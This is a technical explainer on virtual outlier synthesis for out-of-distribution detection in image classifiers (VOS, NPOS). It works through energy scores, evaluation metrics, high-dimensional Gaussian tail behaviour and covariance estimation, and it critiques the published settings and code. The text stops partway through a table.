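# Virtual outliers sampled from low-density regions of feature space: VOS, NPOS and their successors

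## Why train a classifier on invented outliers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs from outside the distribution a model was trained on. For an image classifier, these are usually pictures of a class missing from its list of labels. Inputs from the training classes and the training source are in-distribution (ID). Virtual outlier synthesis is a family of training methods for this task that needs no OOD images. During training, an algorithm samples points, called virtual outliers, from regions of the network's feature space where known data are sparse, and the network learns to distinguish them from the features of real images. *VOS* (Virtual Outlier Synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) samples the points from the tails of fitted Gaussian distributions. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses distances between neighbouring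 features instead of Gaussians.

A street-scene detector trained on cars, pedestrians and traffic signs will at some point encounter an object outside those classes. Du and colleagues show a detector labelling a moose with high confidence as one of its training classes. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example, in which a diagnostic system confidently reports a new disease as a known one.

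### Confidence far from the data

A neural classifier normally ends in a linear layer, which maps a vector called the penultimate feature to one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence.

In the simplest case, a classifier has a single feature x. Class A has its training examples around x = 2, class B around x = −2, and the logits are x for A and −x for B. The probability of A is then 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). This is 98.2% at x = 2, in the middle of A's examples, and 99.9999998% at x = 10, where there was no training data. The classifier is unsure only near x = 0, halfway between the classes. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which grows with distance from x = 0 whether or not there is any data there.

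Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in ReLU networks generally, not only in the toy example. A ReLU network, whose units pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero, is piecewise linear, with finitely many pieces. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually enters a piece that it never leaves. From there on, each logit grows at its own constant rate. The fastest-growing logit increases its lead over the others, so confidence tends to 100%. Under a weak condition on the weights, this holds for almost every input.

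The theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues point out, because pixel values are bounded. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) add that layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each input, keeps the logits bounded and removes the effect. But a classifier can still be overconfident on ordinary images. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Its confidence was 0.99 on a photograph of a house number and 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 picture.

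Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. It minimises the average error on labelled examples from known classes, and Du (2025) argues in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* that this objective contains no term for inputs outside those classes. The resulting boundaries separate the known classes from each other and extend into regions with no training data.

### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

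The usual remedy is to let the model abstain. A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. If the score falls on the wrong side, the system withholds the classifier's label and may call a doctor or switch to another sensor. The score can be the classifier's confidence, but as the house number example shows, confidence on an outlier may be so close to confidence on familiar inputs that a threshold can barely separate them.

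Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score instead:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)),

where fₖ(x) is the logit of class k. Higher energy means more OOD. For the two pictures above, the energies were −11.19 (the CIFAR-10 picture) and −7.11 (the house number), a gap wide enough for a threshold. The gain comes from information that softmax throws away. Add 5 to every logit and the probabilities stay the same, while the energy drops by 5.

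Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, depends on the logits only through softmax, so it does not determine their overall level. Liu and colleagues describe the energy as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs, but this requires exp(fₖ(x)) to equal the joint density of input and class up to a constant, which ordinary training does not enforce. In the one-feature example, the energy is −2.02 at x = 2 and −10.00 at x = 10, so the energy score ranks the empty region as *more* in-distribution than the training data. Raising the energy there requires something beyond cross-entropy, and VOS uses its outliers for this.

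Two metrics recur in this literature. For FPR95, the evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then counts the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. Lower is better. AUROC needs no threshold: it is the probability that a random ID input scores as more ID than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Suppose a detector gives ten inputs these energies:

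| Energy | −12 | −11 | −10 | −9 | −8 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True origin | ID | ID | OOD | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD |

With only five ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold is −6. Two of the five OOD inputs, at −10 and −7, are also accepted, so FPR95 is 40%. The ID input has the lower energy in 21 of the 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD input, so AUROC is 84%. If the ID input at −6 moves to −2, AUROC falls to 72%, but FPR95 rises to 100%, because the threshold must rise to −2 to accept all five ID inputs, and every OOD input is then accepted too. FPR95 is more sensitive than AUROC to the tail of the ID scores, so the two can rank methods differently.

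In tests by Liu and colleagues, the energy score lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 across six OOD datasets from 51.04% to 33.01% without retraining. Average AUROC rose by about one point, from 90.90% to 91.88%.

Papers differ on which class counts as positive, which matters when comparing their results. VOS and the energy paper treat ID as positive, as in the definition above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats OOD as positive, so its false positives are ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags as OOD.

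The difficulty of OOD detection depends heavily on the OOD data. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs clearly do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show ordinary objects, as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far. For ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, they found no clear division by meaning and grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so "near" there partly means "difficult". A change in style or image quality alone does not make an input near-OOD or far-OOD, because the classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog.

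### Detection as finding a level set

Tao and colleagues define the task in terms of p(x), the density of ID data. The detector should flag every x with p(x) ≤ β, where β is low enough that only 5% of ID data fall in the flagged region. The boundary, where p(x) = β, is a level set of the density. Drawing this boundary does not require estimating p directly, which is hard in high dimensions.

Suppose a training set holds equal numbers of ID samples, with density p, and outliers, with density q, and a binary classifier learns to tell them apart. At any point x, the best possible estimate of the probability that x is ID is

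p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), with r(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The predicted probability that x is ID rises with r(x), so the classifier has learned the ratio of the two densities, even though its training never computes either one. If ID samples make up a share s of the training set instead of half, the probability exceeds 50% exactly when r(x) exceeds (1 − s)/s, so s sets the threshold on r(x).

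Practitioners were training classifiers to separate normal data from artificial "abnormal" samples long before deep networks took up the idea. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) showed that this approach is sound if the sampling distribution is well chosen. Suppose the goal is to find the region where the density of normal data, measured relative to a reference distribution, exceeds a level ρ. The method draws the artificial samples from that reference distribution and gives the normal class a weight of 1/(1 + ρ) in the classification problem. As the classification error approaches its minimum, the estimated region converges on the true one.

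What counts as an anomaly depends partly on the reference distribution, from which the outliers are drawn. Suppose the ID data follow a standard Gaussian centred at 0, with equal numbers of ID samples and outliers. If the outliers are uniform between −10 and 10, the ideal classifier accepts everything between about −2.04 and 2.04, which is a level set of the ID density. If the outliers instead come from a Gaussian of the same width centred at 5, the ideal classifier accepts everything to the left of x = 2.5, including x = −100, even though the ID data and the learning algorithm are unchanged.

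Uniform noise is a poor choice of outliers for images. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that an optimal discriminator trained against uniform noise ranks inputs exactly as the ID density would, and pointed out that learning to tell photographs from static teaches a network very little about photographs of other things. They also showed that several popular training losses, including the energy-based loss of Liu and colleagues, lead in the ideal limit to the same ranking as a simple binary discriminator. These results assume optimal classifiers and unlimited data, and real networks can be far from that limit, but in their experiments methods trained in the same way did perform similarly. This makes the choice of outliers more important relative to the choice of loss.

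Tao and colleagues define the outlier density q as the ID density p restricted to its tail, the region where p(x) ≤ β, and rescaled. In their derivation, ID samples come only from outside the tail, so the two sets cannot overlap and the optimal boundary is the β level set whatever the mixture proportions. Actual training also includes ID samples from the tail, but the boundary stays the same if there are equal numbers of ID samples and outliers. Inside the tail, the ratio p/q is constant and equals the tail's share of the ID data, here 0.05, so the ideal classifier still gives every point there less than a 5% probability of being ID.

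Outliers sampled from the tail of p cluster just beyond the bulk of the data, and very few fall far away. In regions with neither data nor outliers, the network has no samples from which to learn the ratio, so it extrapolates. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend training outliers that cover the whole input space. Rashid and colleagues show the problem in a two-class toy example, where a network trained with outliers loses confidence just outside the data, as intended, but regains it farther away.

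### Features instead of pixels

The established source of outliers is real images. In Outlier Exposure, developers add a large, varied auxiliary collection of images and train the classifier to give near-uniform probabilities on them. Du and colleagues object that such a collection is expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain, and that someone must remove every image that overlaps with the known classes.

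Du and colleagues give two reasons for inventing features rather than images. The first is that feature space has fewer dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, while the penultimate feature of a standard ResNet-50 classifier has 2,048. Finding the sparse outskirts of a distribution is still difficult in 2,048 dimensions, but far less so, and training has already arranged those dimensions around the differences between classes. The second reason is that inventing images requires a generative model, such as a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is hard to train, whereas the classifier already produces features. An invented feature vector is usable without a corresponding image because the last linear layer turns any vector of the right length into logits, and the logits give an energy.

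The evidence on GANs fits the complaint about difficulty. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Du and colleagues report an average AUROC of 89.60% for GAN-made outliers on the WideResNet architecture but 54.14%, barely above chance, on DenseNet. They also compared sources of outliers for an object detector trained on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of twenty everyday classes, with COCO images as OOD. GAN images gave an AUROC of 83.67% and VOS gave 88.70%. Blending the pixels of known objects did much worse, at 61.23% and 63.99% for two blending settings, and lowered the detector's accuracy on its own classes.

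The same comparison suggests that generating outliers in feature space is not enough by itself. Plain Gaussian noise used directly as outlier features reached 85.98%, ahead of the GAN, but Gaussian noise added to real ID features reached only 68.02%. Both kinds of outlier are in feature space, so the 18-point gap must come from where they are located within it. The comparison covers only one detector and one OOD dataset. VOS's own score had a standard deviation of 1.2 points over three runs, so differences of two or three points deserve little weight, but chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap.

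Moving to features also changes what the detector can find. Density depends on the coordinates used to measure it, and a network changes those coordinates in a strongly nonlinear way, so an image that is rare in pixel space may have a common feature vector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that feature-based methods in general test whether an input produces atypical features, not whether it comes from a different distribution. Training a network to separate cats from dogs does not require it to preserve whatever distinguishes a fox from both. If the fox's feature vector lands among those of the dogs, no boundary in feature space can reject the fox without also rejecting dogs, wherever the sampler puts its outliers.

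## Fitting Gaussians and sampling their tails

Sampling from a low-density region requires an estimate of the density. Du and colleagues assume that the penultimate-layer features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with a separate mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes (a tied covariance). Tao and colleagues call this "a strong and restrictive assumption", and real features may not satisfy it. Even if they did, the outliers would lie closer to the data than a two-dimensional picture suggests, because Gaussians behave differently in high dimensions.

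### From queues to outliers

An image classifier computes one penultimate feature per image. An object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it, computes one per box. Recomputing the features of the whole training set after every weight update would be too slow, so VOS keeps a queue of recent features for each class. At each iteration, the sampler does the following:

1. It adds the features of the current batch to the queues of their classes and removes the same number of old ones.
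2. It averages the features hᵢ in each queue to get the class mean, μₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σᵢ hᵢ, where Nₖ is the number of features in the queue of class k.
3. It subtracts from every feature the mean of its own class, and pools the deviations into one covariance matrix, S = (1/N) Σₖ Σᵢ (hᵢ − μₖ)(hᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ, where N is the number of features in all queues together.
4. For each class, it draws 10,000 vectors from the Gaussian with mean μₖ and covariance S.
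5. It computes the density of each draw under that Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as a virtual outlier.

This gives one outlier per class in each iteration. For the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and features of length 1,024, the sampler generates about 205 million random numbers to obtain 20 outliers. An extra loss term then trains the network to give these outliers higher energy than real features.

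Subtracting the class means in step 3 keeps the distances between classes out of S. Without this subtraction, the fitted Gaussians would be wide enough to cover the gaps between classes, and many samples drawn for one class would fall among the features of another.

The features in a queue come from slightly different versions of the network, because the weights change between batches. If a class appears ten times per batch, a queue of 1,000 holds features from the last hundred batches. A longer queue therefore gives a more precise estimate of a somewhat older distribution. Because all queues are the same length, a rare class influences S as much as a common one.

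The open-source library pytorch-ood includes an adapted version of the script that Du and colleagues released for CIFAR-10. In its *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.vos*, sampling starts only once every class's queue is full, so one rare class can delay it for all the others. The documentation there describes the selected draws as those with the highest density, but the code selects those with the lowest.

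### Why the threshold is a rank

Formally, Du and colleagues define a virtual outlier for class k as a draw v whose density is below a small threshold ε:

(2π)^(−m/2) |S|^(−1/2) exp(−d²/2) < ε, with d² = (v − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − μₖ).

Here m is the dimension of the feature vector, |S| is the determinant of S, and d is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far v is from the class mean in units of the fitted spread. Within one iteration, only d varies among the draws for a class, so the least likely draw is the one with the largest d.

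Du and colleagues do not pick a value for ε, because it can be "infinitesimally small". For example, if m = 1,024 and S is the identity matrix, the density is about 10^−409 at the class mean, where it is highest, about 10^−631 at a typical draw, and about 10^−669 at the least likely of 10,000 draws. Double-precision arithmetic rounds all three to zero.

Software can avoid the rounding by using logarithms, as pytorch-ood does, but a fixed ε would still fail. Doubling every feature value leaves the arrangement of the classes unchanged but divides all densities by 2^1,024, or about 10^308. If the scale of the features drifts during training, the same ε could accept every draw at one stage and none at another.

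VOS therefore sets ε to the t-th smallest density among the 10,000 draws, with t = 1 in all the main experiments. In the instructions for the released code, Du, Wang and colleagues say that the pool size and the number of draws kept serve to approximate the likelihood threshold, and they use the same values, 10,000 and 1, for CIFAR-10. With these values, the outlier comes from roughly the outermost 0.01% of the fitted Gaussian, whatever its scale, which is much further into the tail than the 5% region in Tao and colleagues' definition.

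Selecting by rank also means that the sampler always returns something. Step 5 compares the draws only with each other, not with real features, so every class has a "least likely" draw even if its Gaussian fits badly.

### How far out the least likely draw lies

Du and colleagues illustrate VOS with two-dimensional data, where the outliers can surround the classes at a visible distance. They do not calculate how this distance depends on m, but the calculation is short for an exact Gaussian.

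Any draw from the Gaussian has the form v = μₖ + Lz, where LLᵀ = S and z is a vector of m independent standard normal numbers. Substituting this into the formula for d² cancels S and leaves

d² = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₘ².

A sum of m squared standard normal numbers follows the chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. Its mean is m, so the root-mean-square distance of a draw is √m. The largest of 10,000 distances is typically close to the 0.9999 quantile, the value that only one draw in 10,000 exceeds. The following figures come from this distribution, not from the experiments of Du and colleagues:

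| Feature length m | Ordinary draw (root mean square) | Least likely of 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 3.03 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 1.24 |
| 1,024 | 32.0 | 34.7 | 1.08 |
| 2,048 | 45.3 | 47.9 | 1.06 |

The difference between the two distances falls only from 2.9 at m = 2 to 2.7 at m = 1,024. The variance of d² is 2m, so the standard deviation of d is about 0.7 for any large m, while the typical distance grows with √m. In high dimensions, almost all draws therefore lie in a thin shell far from the mean, and the least likely one lies just outside it.

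Raising the number of draws per class from 10,000 to a million would move the outlier at m = 1,024 only from a distance of 34.7 to about 35.4. The probability that a draw lands at twice the typical distance is below 10^−358, so no feasible number of draws would produce one that far out.

The outlier's direction is also ordinary. For a Gaussian, the direction of z is uniformly random and independent of its length, so selecting the longest z does not favour any direction. VOS could get the same outliers with much less computation by drawing one random direction and one large radius. The extra distance is spread evenly over all 1,024 directions, so in any single direction the outlier's root-mean-square deviation from the class mean is 1.08 standard deviations, compared with 1 for an ordinary draw.

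The energy depends on a feature only through the logits, and each logit measures the feature along one direction, so with 20 classes the energy depends on at most 20 of the 1,024 directions. Even if a scoring rule also used each vector's class, the best possible function of 20 logits would separate the kept draws from ordinary draws with an AUROC of only about 64%. If training separates the outliers from the real features much better than that, the real features must differ from the fitted Gaussians in some way.

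An 8% difference is still detectable when all 1,024 coordinates are used together. The outlier lies almost four standard deviations beyond the typical distance, so a detector that measured Mahalanobis distance with the correct mean and covariance would rarely confuse it with an ordinary draw. But VOS has to estimate the mean and covariance from the queues.

### Estimating the covariance

The detector's features just before the classification branch have length 1,024, so the symmetric covariance matrix S has 1,024 × 1,025 / 2 = 524,800 distinct entries. For PASCAL VOC, the queues hold 1,000 features for each of 20 classes. For Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD-100k), which has ten classes, the main text of Du and colleagues also gives 1,000 per class, but the appendix gives 300, because some classes have few boxes. With 300 per class, all the entries of S are estimated from 3,000 feature vectors.

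Each vector contributes 1,024 numbers, so it may still be possible to estimate a shared covariance matrix, but not a separate one for each class. The deviations of 300 features from their mean span at most 299 directions, so the estimated variance would be zero in at least 725 directions. The matrix would then have no inverse, leaving the Gaussian density undefined. Even 1,000 features per class would be too few. Pooling the BDD-100k classes gives up to 2,990 independent deviations, which is enough for an invertible matrix but not for an accurate one.

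The error is easiest to see when the true variance is 1 in every direction. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, then gives the range of variances the estimate would have along its principal directions. The last column of the table gives the typical Mahalanobis distance, computed with the estimated S, for a new feature drawn from the true distribution. The CIFAR-10 row assumes 128 features, as in a WideResNet-40 with a widening factor of 2.

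| Queues | m | Estimated variances (true value 1) | Least likely draw | New real feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 × 1,000 | 128 | 0.79 to 1.24 | 14.0 | 11.4 |
| PASCAL VOC, 20 × 1,000 | 1,024 | 0.60 to 1.5 | 34.7 | 32.9 |
| BDD-100k, 10 × 300 | 1,024 | 0.17 to 2.5 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

In the BDD-100k row, a new real feature is typically further out than the virtual outlier, so most new pedestrians and cars would be less likely under the fitted density than the draw that VOS labels as an outlier. The queued features have a root-mean-square distance of exactly 32.0 because the sampler fitted S to them. But a new feature also varies in directions whose variance S underestimates, and the Mahalanobis distance magnifies those deviations.

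The outliers are fairly well placed on average. Measured with the true covariance, they would still lie at a distance of about 34.7, and the new features at about 32, because the overestimated and underestimated variances roughly cancel. The estimation error distorts the shape of the sampled cloud more than its size. These figures assume independent Gaussian features, but boxes from the same image are not independent, so the real error is probably larger.

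### The term on the diagonal

pytorch-ood adds 0.0001 to every diagonal entry of S, a term absent from the published formula. It keeps S invertible when the stored features do not vary at all in some direction, for example because a unit of the network outputs zero for every one of them. The code has no fixed feature length. It takes m from the last layer of whatever network it is training.

This small addition makes the draws vary with a standard deviation of 0.01 even in directions without any real variation. Each such direction contributes as much to d² as one in which the features vary widely, because d² measures deviations in units of the fitted spread. Suppose that real features vary in only 124 of 1,024 directions. Most of the outlier's extra distance then comes from movements of about 0.01 in the other 900. In the 124 directions, the outlier is again only about 8% further out than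 an ordinary draw, whereas sampling in those directions alone would have put it about 24% further out.

### Classes with different spreads

Pooling makes the estimate more stable, but it also gives every class the same shape. Suppose two classes have four stored features each, with class A at (3, 0), (5, 0), (4, −1) and (4, 1), and class B at (−7, 0), (−1, 0), (−4, −1) and (−4, 1). The horizontal variance is 0.5 for A and 4.5 for B, and the pooled variance is 2.5, a standard deviation of 1.58.

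In two dimensions, the least likely of 10,000 draws has a Mahalanobis distance of about 4.3. If it lies in the horizontal direction, it is 6.8 units from its class mean. This distance is 9.6 of A's own standard deviations but only 3.2 of B's, so the outliers are too far from the compact class and relatively close to the wide one. An outlier of A that lies to the left of A's mean is at −2.8, in the middle of B. The sampler does not reject it, because step 5 uses only the density under A.

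With 1,024 dimensions, an outlier of one class is much less likely to land on another, since it deviates so little in any single direction. But differences in spread become more serious. A class whose standard deviation is 10% above the tied value in every direction would hardly matter in two dimensions. In 1,024, its features have a typical distance of 35.2 from the mean, while the outlier stays at 34.7, so about three-quarters of the real features in that class are further from the mean than the outlier is.

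### What changing the sampler's settings did

Du and colleagues varied the number of draws kept, the queue length and the starting iteration for a detector trained on PASCAL VOC. They used the PASCAL VOC validation images with added speckle noise as OOD data. This avoids choosing settings on the test data, but the images show the same twenty classes as the training set, so the experiments measure how well the detector flags image corruption rather than unfamiliar objects. The tables give one value per setting without a standard deviation.

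The number of draws kept per class, t, had the largest effect of the three:

| t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (%) | 83.41 | 82.31 | 82.20 | 80.86 | 78.66 | 78.06 | 79.53 | 74.33 |
| FPR95 (%) | 54.69 | 57.96 | 62.39 | 69.72 | 57.57 | 74.03 | 60.12 | 76.25 |

Du and colleagues conclude that a smaller t works well. AUROC does fall by nine points from t = 1 to t = 10, but FPR95 drops by 12 points between t = 4 and t = 5 and then rises by 16 at t = 6. No property of the sampler explains these jumps, which look more like variation between training runs.

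Distance probably doesn't explain the overall decline either. For m = 1,024, the tenth least likely draw lies at about 34.2 and the least likely at 34.7, a difference of over 1%. A larger t also produces more outliers, 200 instead of 20 per iteration. In pytorch-ood, real features and outliers enter a single binary classification loss, so adding outliers increases their weight relative to the real features. The published formula averages the two groups separately, which would remove this effect. If the detector's code works like pytorch-ood's, the experiment varied the balance between real features and outliers at least as much as the threshold.

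Even at t = 10, all outliers come from the outermost 0.1% of the Gaussian. Du and colleagues did not try keeping a random draw instead of the least likely one, which would have directly tested whether the tail matters. The closest substitute is their comparison of outlier sources, in which plain Gaussian noise, without any fitting, came within three points of VOS.

Longer queues helped overall, though not steadily:

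| Queue length per class | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (%) | 77.04 | 79.96 | 80.20 | 77.68 | 81.99 | 82.26 | 83.41 |
| FPR95 (%) | 68.42 | 59.77 | 57.80 | 66.85 | 57.32 | 51.43 | 54.69 |

Du and colleagues attribute the gain to more precise estimates of the Gaussian parameters. The results at the two ends of the table are consistent with that. With 50 features per class, the 20 queues hold 1,000 vectors, whose deviations span at most 980 of the 1,024 directions, so the formula for S gives a matrix with no inverse. This run therefore almost certainly depended on an extra term like the one in pytorch-ood. But a queue of 400 did worse than one of 100 on both metrics, even though it should give a much better estimate.

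A precise estimate of S may also matter less than the theory suggests. VOS performed well on BDD-100k, where the estimate is poorest, with an AUROC of 86.87% on COCO images.

The sampler starts partway through training, at iteration 12,000 of 18,000 for the PASCAL VOC detector. Du and colleagues argue that, earlier in training, the classes are not separate enough in feature space for the Gaussians to be useful.

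| Starting iteration | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 14,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (%) | 78.55 | 79.85 | 79.97 | 80.64 | 83.22 | 83.41 | 81.37 | 82.70 |
| FPR95 (%) | 60.01 | 61.47 | 59.62 | 56.85 | 49.55 | 54.69 | 55.39 | 59.36 |

The trend is clearer here. The four runs that introduce outliers at or before iteration 8,000 all have a lower AUROC than the four that introduce them later, even though they train with outliers for longer. The optimum is less certain, since starting at 10,000 gives a better FPR95 than the chosen 12,000 and almost the same AUROC. Starting at 16,000 leaves only 2,000 iterations with outliers and lowers AUROC by less than one point.

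The detector's mean average precision on its own classes hardly changed in these experiments. It stayed between 48.2% and 49.0%, except at t = 10, where it fell to 47.2%.

A separate experiment moved the sampler from the penultimate layer to the one before it, whose features also have length 1,024. Du and colleagues used COCO images as OOD data, so this experiment tests unfamiliar objects. The penultimate layer did better on both datasets, with an FPR95 of 47.53% against 50.24% for the detector trained on PASCAL VOC, and 44.27% against 49.66% for BDD-100k. Du and colleagues attribute this to better class separation in deeper layers. The AUROC differences were only 0.46 and 0.79 points, less than the standard deviations of 1.2 and 2.1 points reported for VOS over three runs. Only the FPR95 difference on BDD-100k, 5.4 points against a standard deviation of 2.0, is clearly larger than the variation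 between runs.

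## Sampling around the most isolated training features

NPOS replaces the fitted Gaussians of VOS with distances between features. It selects training features with few others nearby, adds random noise to them, and keeps the results that land farthest from the data. Tao and colleagues write that NPOS "does not make any distributional assumption on the ID embeddings" (feature vectors). It fits no distribution to the features, but it needs a distance measure, a neighbourhood size and a noise scale, and the published settings bring back some of the assumptions that Tao and colleagues wanted to drop.

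### The derivation

The target is the outlier density q from the discussion of level sets: the ID density restricted to the tail, where it is at most β, and rescaled. Rejection sampling is a standard way to draw from such a density. It draws candidates from an easier distribution and discards some of them, with probabilities that make the survivors follow the target. For NPOS, the steps are:

1. Pick one of the n training features, h(xᵢ), at random.
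2. Draw a candidate v from a Gaussian centred on that feature, with variance σ² in every direction.
3. Accept v with probability q(v) / (M p̂(v)), where p̂ is the estimated ID density and M is an upper bound on q/p̂.

Steps 1 and 2 together draw from

p̂(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(v; h(xᵢ), σ²I).

This is a kernel density estimate, which replaces every data point with a small Gaussian bump (the kernel) and averages the bumps. It can take any shape the data have, including several separate clumps per class.

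Let Z be the tail's probability under p̂. Then q equals p̂/Z inside the tail and zero outside it, so q/p̂ is either 1/Z or 0. With M = 1/Z, the acceptance probability is 1 inside the tail and 0 outside. Step 3 therefore accepts v exactly when p̂(v) is below β, and the accepted candidates follow q exactly, with p̂ as the only approximation.

The sampler accepts a share Z of the candidates, so if Z is 5%, it needs about twenty candidates per outlier. Tao and colleagues consider this too much computation during training, because most candidates fall in dense regions and step 3 rejects them.

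### The procedure that runs

The practical version starts from features that are already isolated. Like VOS, it keeps a queue of recent features for each class. At each iteration, the sampler does the following:

1. It updates the queues with the features of the current batch.
2. It scales each feature to length one, z = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and computes its k-NN distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class.
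3. It selects the m features with the largest k-NN distances in each class as boundary samples.
4. It draws p candidates around each boundary sample by adding Gaussian noise with variance σ².
5. Of the p candidates for each boundary sample, it keeps the one with the largest k-NN distance.

Suppose a class has six one-dimensional features at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, and ignore the scaling in step 2. With k = 2, their k-NN distances are 2, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 6, so for m = 1 the boundary sample is 9. If the noise produces candidates at 7.5, 8.6, 9.8 and 10.9, their k-NN distances are 3.5, 4.6, 5.8 and 6.9. The sampler keeps 10.9, the candidate farthest from the rest of the class.

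This procedure no longer samples from q. It has no threshold β, and step 5 selects candidates by rank, as VOS does. Every boundary sample therefore yields an outlier, even if all its candidates lie in a dense region. No setting corresponds to the 5% tail. The kept candidates are also more extreme than draws from q, which mostly lie just beyond the level set.

The derivation uses one density for all classes together, while the procedure measures k-NN distance within one class, so a candidate generated from a cat's feature can land among dog features and still count as isolated. The procedure also measures distance between normalised features, but the published formula adds the noise to h(x), which can have any length.

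The shortcut may not save any draws. In the main experiments p is 1,000, so the sampler discards 999 candidates for each one it keeps, compared with about 19 in the derivation. The saving must come from comparing candidates with a short queue instead of the whole training set.

Even the number of outliers is uncertain. With 100 classes, m = 300 and p = 1,000, the printed algorithm would create 30 million candidates per iteration and keep 30,000, or 300 per class. But when Tao and colleagues ran VOS as a baseline with the same number of outliers as NPOS, they drew 60,000 points per class and kept six. Either the experiments used far fewer than m boundary samples, or the printed algorithm omits a further selection step.

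### When half the class is the neighbourhood

A large k-NN distance normally indicates low density. If the k nearest of n points lie within a distance d of some location, the density there is roughly proportional to k/(n dᴰ), where D is the dimension. This works if the density is nearly constant within the distance d, so k has to be small compared with n. Tao and colleagues used these settings for networks trained from scratch:

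| Setting | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Queue per class | 600 | 1,000 |
| k | 300 | 400 |
| Boundary samples per class, m | 200 | 300 |
| Noise variance, σ² | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First epoch with outliers (of 500) | 200 | 200 |

ImageNet-100 is a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. On the CIFAR datasets, k is half the queue size, so the k-NN distance is roughly the median distance from a feature to the other features in its class. This measures how far the feature is from the bulk of its class rather than how sparse its surroundings are.

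If a class forms one round cluster, the two orderings agree. A feature's median distance to the rest of its class grows with its distance from the centre, so NPOS ranks features much as a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions would. The orderings disagree when a class has several clumps. Suppose the class "airplane" has 600 queued features, with 400 from planes on the ground in one tight clump and 200 from planes in the air in another. Each feature in the smaller clump has only 199 neighbours there, so its 300th nearest neighbour is far away in the larger clump. In the larger clump, the 300th nearest neighbour is close by. With m = 200, NPOS therefore selects exactly the 200 planes in the air as boundary samples, however densely packed they are, even though they are an ordinary kind of airplane.

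A kernel density estimate with a narrow kernel would handle this case correctly, and avoiding such errors is the main reason to use a non-parametric method. With k set to half the queue size, NPOS, like VOS, works best when each class is a single cluster.

The value of m also matters. On CIFAR, a third of each queue counts as boundary, whereas the definition of the level set uses a 5% tail. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a queue of 600 also contains at least 100 images more than once, with features from different training steps. These copies tend to be close together, which makes the neighbourhood look denser than it is. This hardly changes the distances at k = 300, but it would distort them at a very small k.

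Scaling features to length one makes the ranking depend only on direction, because the squared distance between two normalised features is ‖z − z′‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. This suits a network whose classification loss also compares directions, as in NPOS, but it rules out finding features that are unusual only in length.

### How long the noise is

Noise with variance σ² in each of D directions has a root-mean-square length of σ√D. For σ² = 0.1 and D = 128, this is √12.8, or about 3.6. Normalised features have length 1, so two of them are never more than 2 apart. If the seeds (the boundary samples to which the sampler adds noise) were normalised, the noise would be longer than the largest possible distance between two real features.

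Tao and colleagues consistently give σ² as 0.1, so 0.1 is the variance. In code, it is easy to multiply standard normal numbers by 0.1 instead, which makes 0.1 the standard deviation and shortens the noise to about 1.1 when the feature dimension D is 128. The paper doesn't specify D. The ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks used for CIFAR normally have penultimate features of length 512, and ResNet-101, used for ImageNet-100, has features of length 2,048. A projection layer with 128 outputs is also common in networks that compare directions.

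The direction of the noise is nearly perpendicular to the seed. *A Sampling-Based Domain Generalization Study with Diffusion Generative Models* (2023) lists this among the known properties of high-dimensional space: two random points are almost always nearly orthogonal. The angle between a normalised seed and a typical candidate is therefore close to the arctangent of the noise length:

| D | Noise length, variance 0.1 | Angle from seed | Noise length, standard deviation 0.1 | Angle from seed |
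|---|---|---|---|---|
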